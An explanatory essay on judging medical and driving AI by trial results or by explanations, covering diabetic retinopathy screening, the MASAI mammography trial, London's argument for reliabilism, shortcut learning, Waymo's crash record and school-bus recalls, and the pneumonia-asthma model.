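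The authorisation covers only one disease, and an eye can have others. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program gave six of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six would have had glaucoma. These results were not errors by the program's own standard, because it was not meant to look for glaucoma. But a patient who hears that the eye test was negative may reasonably think it covered the whole eye and skip the examination that would have found the problem. A plain statement of what the program doesn't check would help such a patient much more than an explanation of its output.

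The evidence also applies to a particular version of a system. In June 2022 the FDA (2022) cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR in a separate decision. The company later paired an improved system with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new prospective study of that combination at eight primary care practices. Competitors have to produce their own evidence. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

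### Fewer radiologists for each mammogram

Sweden offers women aged 40 to 74 a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either ordinary double reading or reading supported by an AI system, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

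Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or above, but the radiologists were told to read the image before turning on the marks. They could see the risk score from the start. For the 1% of mammograms that the software rated riskiest, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless it was obviously a false alarm.

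Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, and called back only slightly more women, 1,110 compared with 1,027. The software failed on 342 mammograms, which then got ordinary double reading. The researchers were right to still count those women in the AI group, because a hospital that adopts the software will also have to deal with its failures.

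The researchers checked for harm partway through the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen.

Some cancers found at screening would never have caused any trouble, so finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These include cancers that the radiologists overlooked and fast-growing ones that appeared afterwards. The AI system's main attraction was that it saved work, so the researchers ran a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the system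 was not much worse than double reading. They decided beforehand to tolerate at most a 20% increase in interval cancers, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's rate had to lie below 1.20.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, so R was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI system narrowly passed. The result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because it is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

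Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, judging by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, some may never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be luck. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring because these are the most likely to be harmless. The published analyses don't report whether fewer women died.

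Randomisation makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals that use AI with hospitals that don't. The women in the two groups differed only by chance, so nobody has to understand the neural network to attribute the extra detections to the new way of working. But the trial tested the software together with 16 radiologists (most of them very experienced), a set of rules about who reads what, and X-ray machines from a single manufacturer. It would not justify letting the software clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist at all, and in countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to eliminate.

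Britain's health service is testing AI-assisted breast screening itself rather than simply adopting the Swedish result. In November 2026 NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced a study of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, which will test whether most mammograms can be read by one specialist and an AI tool instead of two specialists.

### London's case for results over reasons

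Neither trial required anyone to know why the software scored an image as it did. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long used treatments without knowing why they work, and is often right to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' mood for half a century, and are still not certain why it works. A structural engineer can justify a bridge from known laws because those laws cover nearly everything that determines whether it stands. Medical theory has much bigger gaps, so a treatment can follow logically from it and still hurt people.

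One of London's examples is radical mastectomy. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Any patient could understand the reasoning, but it took a series of clinical trials to show it was wrong. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, although researchers had good reason to expect each to work.

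London concludes that insisting on explanations can kill people if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate model. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people with diabetes, of whom 2,000 have retinopathy. A black box detects 87% of them and a simple formula detects 82%. The formula misses 100 more people, some of whom may lose their sight. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients would gain another benefit worth the risk.

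London wants hospitals to require more than a good test score before they trust a model. He argues that regulators should name the specific task a model is for, as they do with drugs, and discourage other uses. Developers should test the model on data from varied settings to find the conditions in which its accuracy drops. They should then compare it with current care in prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should keep auditing the model after adopting it. London applies the same reasoning to the pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as lower-risk. He thinks its predictions were accurate, but for a different question from the one its critics had in mind.

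Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, classes this view as reliabilism, which in this debate means that a good record of being right can justify trust in a method even if nobody can follow how it works. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold another version, in which a doctor's trust depends on validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Grote finds these conditions sensible but vague. Durán and Jongsma formally define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one. Grote objects that a slightly improved version of a bad model would then count as reliable.

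IDx-DR meets most of London's conditions, since it has a designated use and a prospective trial in the kind of office where people use it. But that trial measured agreement with expert graders and did not follow patients to see whether they kept more of their sight. MASAI came closer to what London asks for because it measured interval cancers, which are a health outcome for patients.

### Accuracy and what patients gain from it

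London's critics agree that accuracy matters but doubt that the most accurate model is always best for patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, point out that a diagnosis helps nobody until a doctor and a patient act on it. Doctors may ignore a program they don't understand. Psychologists have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it do well, particularly if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake, or find it opaque. If a black box finds 87% of cases but doctors act on only 80% of its warnings, about 70% of patients with the disease benefit. If a simpler model finds 82% of cases and doctors act on 90% of its warnings, about 74% benefit.

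These numbers are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues likewise present the reversal as a possibility, without citing a trial in which it happened. They also argue that developers have a practical reason to respect doctors' preference for interpretable models, even if it is only a prejudice, because a system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

The benefit of screening software can depend heavily on the people using it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Working in pairs, they found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI they caught 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had caught without it. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, so they raised far fewer false alarms. In the original,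 ordinary screening, radiologists had found 61% of the cancers in these mammograms, with a specificity of 98%.

The most likely reason is that the radiologists were unusually suspicious because the test contained so many cancers, and the software, which its developers had calibrated for ordinary screening, brought their suspicion back towards its usual level. This makes the experiment a poor guide to what happens in a real clinic. In MASAI, radiologists with AI support found more cancers and raised hardly any more false alarms. But Hatherley and colleagues are right that a table of the software's own accuracy would not have predicted either result.

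Their objection weakens London's argument less than they suggest. London also asks for trials that compare a model with current care and measure what happens to patients, and such a trial includes both doctors who ignore the software and doctors who trust it too much. If an interpretable model leads to better care, the trial should show it. The objection is much stronger against hospitals that buy a model because of its test accuracy, and in 2022 Hatherley and colleagues could point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had benefited patients. MASAI has since provided some evidence of benefit, at least for one way of using one program.

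Patients' behaviour matters even when no doctor interprets the image. Someone who gets a positive result from IDx-DR still has to make an appointment with an eye specialist and turn up. A picture of the damage might persuade some people to go. Researchers could test this by giving the picture to half of the patients and comparing how many in each half see a specialist.

### Hidden shortcuts and new hospitals

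Grote's main objection is to the comparison with drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas the input to a medical image model depends on the camera, the lighting and the habits of the staff. Doctors can often assume that a drug that worked in a good trial will work on similar patients elsewhere. Grote argues that they cannot assume this of a model, because a change in its inputs, known as distribution shift, may severely reduce its performance even in another hospital in the same city.

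One of Grote's examples is a model for detecting retinopathy that outperformed eye specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs taken at a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. An explanation of the model would not have prevented this serious failure, but anyone who had tried the model at the hospital would have noticed it. The IDx-DR trial measured this problem by having novices take the photographs in ordinary offices, where the program could grade those of 96.1% of patients.

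High accuracy can hide a more worrying failure. Grote describes work by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, who in 2021 examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks were highly accurate, but many relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture, or the position of the patient's shoulders rather than signs of disease in the lungs. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Training rewards the use of any feature that separates the examples, and if the X-rays of sick and healthy people come from different places, a printed letter may separate them better than the lungs do.

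Suppose a developer collects 1,000 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one hospital and 1,000 of healthy people from another, and only the first hospital prints an "R" in the corner of its X-rays. A network that classifies images by the "R" is right every time, including on images the developer held back for testing. At a third hospital that prints an "R" on every X-ray, the network classifies everyone as ill, and the fault is obvious from the first day's results. If instead only the machine on the third hospital's COVID-19 ward prints the letter, the network again looks excellent, and doctors may rely on it until somebody moves the machine and the "R" no longer indicates COVID-19.

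External testing can therefore catch a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the test site. An explanation that highlighted the corner of the image would reveal the shortcut in either hospital, and it would also show the developer what to fix, which a low score does not. DeGrave and colleagues could not have identified printed text and shoulder position from accuracy figures alone. They had to find out what the networks were responding to. Their finding is the best evidence in medical imaging for Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument, because the developers had left out a requirement (use the lungs) that seemed too obvious to write down, and a person recognises the violation on seeing it.

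But explanations of this kind are not very dependable. The usual tool for images is a saliency map, which colours the areas that most affected the output. Grote thinks such maps are good at revealing glaring shortcuts like a printed marker, but they don't show what it was about an area that affected the output. A highlighted patch of lung could mean an infection or a difference in brightness between two X-ray machines. The maps may also misrepresent how the network reached its output. Grote cites an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had learned nothing, and found that some methods often produced much the same picture for both. A doctor reassured by such a map would be making the same kind of mistake as the surgeons who trusted the theory behind radical mastectomy.

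Grote concludes that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work in new places, but still prefers models whose designers build in some interpretability from the start. That preference makes sense for developers, because looking for shortcuts costs much less than a trial of 100,000 women, and it is better to find a shortcut like the printed letter before the trial. It is harder to see why a hospital with patients and machines similar to the trial's should turn down a system that has passed a trial like MASAI because nobody can explain it.

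### After the trial is over

That condition holds less well over time. Performance drift is a gradual change in how well a system works after deployment, as patients, equipment and staff change. Publication is also slow. The MASAI results published in January 2026 are for a version of Transpara that radiologists used in 2021 and 2022. A hospital buying the software today would probably get a newer version, which may well be better but which the trial didn't test.

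Clinics can't easily detect drift. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that, according to the manufacturer, more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR. An eye specialist examines the patients the program flags and discovers any false alarms, but nobody else looks at the photographs of patients it clears, so any disease the program missed may go unnoticed for a year or more. Clinics therefore learn from routine work how many positives are wrong, but not how many cases the program misses, and missed cases are the more dangerous error. The same review notes that the manufacturer, unusually, accepts contractual liability in place of the doctors. This gives the company a reason to look for missed cases, but they are still hard to find.

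Breast screening programmes learn about missed cancers slowly and in small numbers. At the rate in the AI group, a hospital that screens 20,000 women would expect about 31 interval cancers over the following two years. If the software became 20% worse by this measure, the count would rise to about 37. Chance alone often moves such a count by five or six, so the hospital could not tell whether the software had become worse. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a change of that size.

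Hospitals can detect some changes much sooner. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give a score of 10 to about one mammogram in ten, so 5,000 mammograms should produce about 500 scores of 10, and chance would rarely move that total by more than about 40. If a new X-ray machine raised the total to 700, the hospital would know within weeks that something had changed, without waiting for diagnoses. It still wouldn't know whether the radiologists were missing more cancers, and a model can get worse while the distribution of its scores stays the same.

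The most direct way to audit IDx-DR would be to send a random sample of people with negative results to an eye specialist. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people the program cleared (4.3%) had the disease. At that rate, a specialist would expect to find about 22 missed cases among 500 similar patients. If the rate had doubled, the specialist would expect about 43, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The audit would take 500 specialist appointments, and the program was meant to save specialists' time.

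## Self-driving cars and how much a driving record can show

Driving is far more varied than reading a mammogram, and nobody can list every situation a car must handle. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a range of questions about a self-driving car's safety. The most definite is whether any input from a given list, such as certain sensor readings, would make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres. A harder one is whether the car drives safely in cities, because there is no complete list of situations or criteria for that.

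An obvious way around the missing list of situations is to let the cars drive and count the crashes, since traffic supplies the situations. A low count is stronger evidence of safety the farther the cars have driven and the more closely those miles resemble future driving.

### What driving without a failure proves

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing on every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean miles, we can rule out any value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value we can't rule out satisfies

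(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. A car that completes 300 miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below 1 in 100 miles, but the rate could be anywhere below that.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 and 3/p is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a death. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

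The test is also easy for a safe fleet to fail. A fleet as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars must drive if some deaths occur. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a real 20% improvement over human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before putting the cars on sale.

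The blog Driverless Future argues that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, and puts the distance at 291 million miles. The correction is fair, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths aren't independent, but it changes the distance little. Counting injuries instead of deaths matters much more. Police-reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need only 3.9 million miles without one to show that they match the human injury rate.

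All these figures hold only if the miles driven are a fair sample of future miles. But a company usually starts in places its cars can handle and then expands to others, and developers replace the software every few months or sooner. At two million miles a week, roughly the pace of the largest American fleet in 2025, driving 275 million miles on a single version would take more than two and a half years.

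Independence is the least realistic assumption. Human drivers make separate mistakes, but every car in a fleet runs much the same program, so a situation that defeats one is likely to defeat the others. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that driverless taxis froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. If a thousand cars from one fleet pass the same dead traffic light, they provide closer to one independent trial than a thousand.

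The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. By 2024, it had risen back to about 1.20.

### The largest driverless record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the taxis that froze in San Francisco. By Waymo's count, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of ordinary drivers in the same areas. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

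| Crashes on surface streets | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
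| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The counts and reductions come from Waymo's published figures. The intervals follow from the counts if we treat the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for mistakes in the comparison.

The comparison has weaknesses. Police never hear about many injuries that human drivers cause, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for people driving recent models. The company has an interest in the result, but the law requires it to report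 these crashes to the government, its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

These figures are strong evidence that the taxis hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. But Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately from serious injuries. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only come close to the 95% standard.

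Waymo also tested its software on computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are a sensible way to learn about events too rare to wait for, but they include only crashes that human drivers have had, and the software may crash in other ways.

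### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation. NHTSA wrote in its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that similar incidents had highly likely happened before, given how far the fleet had driven.

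By January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen such incidents. None involved a collision, so a table of injury crashes would not include any of them.

A driving record can easily hide such a fault. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a fleet drives two million miles a week, meets a stopped school bus every 1,000 miles, and illegally passes one in every hundred of those buses. That makes 20 illegal passes a week. If one pass in a thousand injures a child, the fleet will injure a child about once a year, which adds 0.01 to its injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's actual rate is 0.67, and nobody could detect so small a change in it, but parents would notice the illegal passes much sooner.

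Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, replied that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better than human drivers. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Peña also said that human drivers in Austin were committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Peña may be right, but comparing Waymo's two dozen violations with the human drivers' 10,000 proves little unless we know how many times each group met a stopped bus.

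The engineers had missed a combination of circumstances, even though school buses were a known hazard and the traffic code is clear about what to do. Waymo explains in the recall report it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its software is also designed to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles" such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. Both rules were sensible, and the cars had followed both before the August release. Someone testing each rule separately could easily have missed the conflict.

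### What it took to find the fault

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, though the report doesn't say whether this was the car in Atlanta. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often, investigated, and found the mistaken calculation. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. On 2 December it decided to issue a formal recall.

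The engineers could tell from the counts that something had gone wrong, but they needed an explanation to know what to change. On video, a car that stops for a bus and then drives off looks much the same whatever the reason. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that Waymo first said the car in the Atlanta incident had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the flashing lights or stop sign. That would be a perception problem, which needs a different fix from a wrong choice between two rules.

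An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the correction, had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot penalise anyone. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. No change to the rule about obstructing buses would have prevented the Waymo from doing so.

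The useful explanation in each case was a record of what the car had detected and predicted, and of the queries it had sent. The passengers didn't need this record, and a fluent account of the car's reasons couldn't have replaced it if the account didn't match the calculation that moved the car. Engineers can also use such records to replay the encounter in simulation with corrected software and see whether the car now waits. But a replay tests only encounters that somebody has recorded or imagined. Waymo reported that it had validated its correction, but violations continued.

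In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), adds that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The explanation in the recall report may well have been correct but covered only part of the problem.

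Once somebody has identified a dangerous situation, measuring how often the cars mishandle it may take only a few thousand trials, whereas checking a national death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 varied encounters with stopped school buses and no violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. A fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week could collect that evidence in a week or two of term. Those encounters would have to include awkward approaches and unusual light patterns, and the engineers would have to start again after changing any software that affects the result.

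### Separate modules or a single network

How easily engineers can find a fault depends partly on the system's design. In a modular design, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where those objects will go, and a planning module chooses a path. Each module may contain neural networks whose workings nobody can follow, but engineers can inspect what passes between the modules. If the perception module outputs "school bus, stop arm extended" and the car still moves, the fault is probably in a later stage.

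In an end-to-end design, a single network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Engineers usually train it to imitate human drivers. The network may learn something equivalent to "the car is blocking the bus", but it need not contain a labelled value for that. If the car passes a school bus, engineers can add examples of drivers waiting, retrain the network, and test whether the car waits. They may never learn why it drove on, and retraining may change its behaviour in other situations.

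Tesla and the British company Wayve favour end-to-end learning. They argue that information is lost between modules. A perception module may reduce a pedestrian to a box with a position and speed, leaving out the glance over the shoulder from which a human driver would recognise that the person is about to cross. Errors can also build up from one module to the next, and engineers have to decide by hand how the planner should weigh goals such as avoiding a puddle against staying in the lane. A single network can learn such trade-offs from examples, and all its parts are trained together to improve its driving.

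Developers who prefer modular systems, such as Mobileye, reply that very rare situations provide too few examples to learn from. They add that separate modules let them test perception on its own and impose firm rules, such as forbidding the planner to pass a school bus with its stop arm extended. Such a rule resembles checking an aircraft advisory against a safe region, but it helps only if the car has recognised the stop arm.

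The school bus fault supports both sides. Engineers could trace it to a change in prediction because prediction was an identifiable part of the system. But the fault arose because a change to one part disrupted another, which advocates of end-to-end training say happens when engineers develop the parts separately.

Two other Waymo recalls show why it helps to separate detection errors from decision errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop, so better flood detection wouldn't have fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. An engineer has to know which of these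 happened before choosing a repair.

The two designs have moved closer together. Waymo trains large parts of its system jointly while keeping readable outputs such as objects and lanes, and Tesla says its network can also produce a picture of the surroundings for engineers to inspect. Such a picture helps engineers check what the network has detected, but it faithfully explains the driving only if the driving depends on it. If a network produces the picture alongside the steering, the picture could differ from what the steering is based on. In a modular system, the planner works only from the readable outputs, so the list of objects is at least part of the real cause of the driving.

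Waymo's crash record can't settle the argument, because it depends on the company's sensors, maps, remote staff and choice of streets as much as on the design of its software.

### What regulators ask for

American regulators have not required either design or asked for a model that people can read. They mostly ask for crash reports, and then for causes and evidence of repair when something goes wrong. In its school bus investigation, NHTSA set out to examine both how Waymo had designed its system to obey the relevant laws and how well the cars obeyed them. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025) asked Waymo in November 2025 whether it had a suitable software fix and whether it would keep its cars off the road while Austin's children travelled to and from school, as the district had requested. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

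Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. This is a structured argument that sets out the hazards, the standard for each and the test evidence that the system meets it. In it, the company explains why it thinks the car is safe enough, but not why the car made a particular decision, such as turning left. A safety case can also miss hazards that nobody thought of.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further on 11 November 2026 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo had made after similar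 incidents in May. Nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that the company's crash rate per mile has been falling.

The falling rate was rightly no defence. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, and a good record at city intersections doesn't protect a worker standing in a closed lane. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo could provide much of that evidence by driving past enough different closures with a specialist behind the wheel. But its earlier correction of this fault failed, and without knowing why, the company would have trouble choosing which closures to test.

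## Predicting deaths from pneumonia with an accurate model of the wrong quantity

A car's crash record measures at least part of what people care about. A hospital's record of deaths is harder to interpret, because whether a patient died depends partly on what the doctors did. In the 1990s, this problem led a team of American researchers to reject their most accurate model for predicting deaths from pneumonia.

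*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the original project, which Caruana had worked on. The aim was to estimate each patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest at home with antibiotics. Home treatment costs far less, and it is safer for people with mild pneumonia, who might catch something worse in hospital.

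The researchers compared models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, so a person can read it one weight at a time.

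Another method in the project learned if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals therefore usually put these patients straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records accurately, but a hospital that followed it would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk of death.

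The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what other faults it had. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care. The logistic regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

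This caution probably reduced accuracy by less than the gap between the two scores. The scores appear to come from work later published as *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which predicted severe complications and some emergencies as well as deaths. In that work, logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients and fell to 0.77 only when trained on all 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its inputs. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.85, not significantly worse than the network. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used a larger dataset and found that eight models, including a neural network, had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

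### Why the test patients could not reveal the fault

The larger dataset covered 14,199 patients admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. This test could not reveal the asthma problem because the test patients came from the same hospitals, which had given the same extra care to people with asthma. The models predicted that patients with asthma would do well, and they did, so correcting the prediction would have lowered the test score.

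The models estimated the risk of death under usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if that person goes home. Write x for what the doctor knows about a patient and a for a treatment. The risk under usual care is

P(death | x) = Σ P(a | x) P(death | x, a)

where the sum runs over the treatments that such patients received. The factor P(a | x) describes doctors' habits. A model that guides admissions changes those habits, and its own predictions may then stop being true.

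In this invented example, 1,000 patients have asthma and another 1,000 don't, but they are otherwise alike. Doctors put 900 of the asthma patients in intensive care, where 4% die, and the other 100 on an ordinary ward, where 14% die. In total, 50 of the asthma patients die, or 5%. All the patients without asthma go to an ordinary ward, and 6% of them die. A perfectly accurate model of these records gives asthma patients a risk of 5% and the others a risk of 6%.

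Now suppose that 20% of the asthma patients and 8% of the others would die if sent home. The hospital has room for only 1,000 people and admits those with the higher predicted risk. It admits the patients without asthma, of whom 60 die, and sends home the patients with asthma, of whom 200 die. If it had done the opposite, there would have been 130 deaths instead of 260.

Admission lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points for a patient with asthma and by 2 points for a patient without it. Doctors should use this difference to decide who gets a bed. Even an accurate prediction of the risk at home would not be quite enough for that decision, because some patients are likely to die wherever doctors treat them.

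### A model that doctors can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients two decades later with a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that raises or lowers the log odds according to one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for two inputs together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training program fits the curves first, then looks for pairs of inputs that reduce the remaining error. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving the model 56 terms in all.

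A doctor can read each curve as a graph. The age curve subtracts 0.27 points for patients under 50, adds nothing at about 70, and adds 0.35 at 86. In this dataset 10.9% of patients died, which corresponds to a starting value of about −2.1. If all the other terms are zero, the predicted risk is therefore about 8.5% for a 40-year-old and 14.7% for an 86-year-old. Each pair of variables appears as a coloured map. The map for age and cancer shows that, among patients with cancer, the youngest are at the highest risk.

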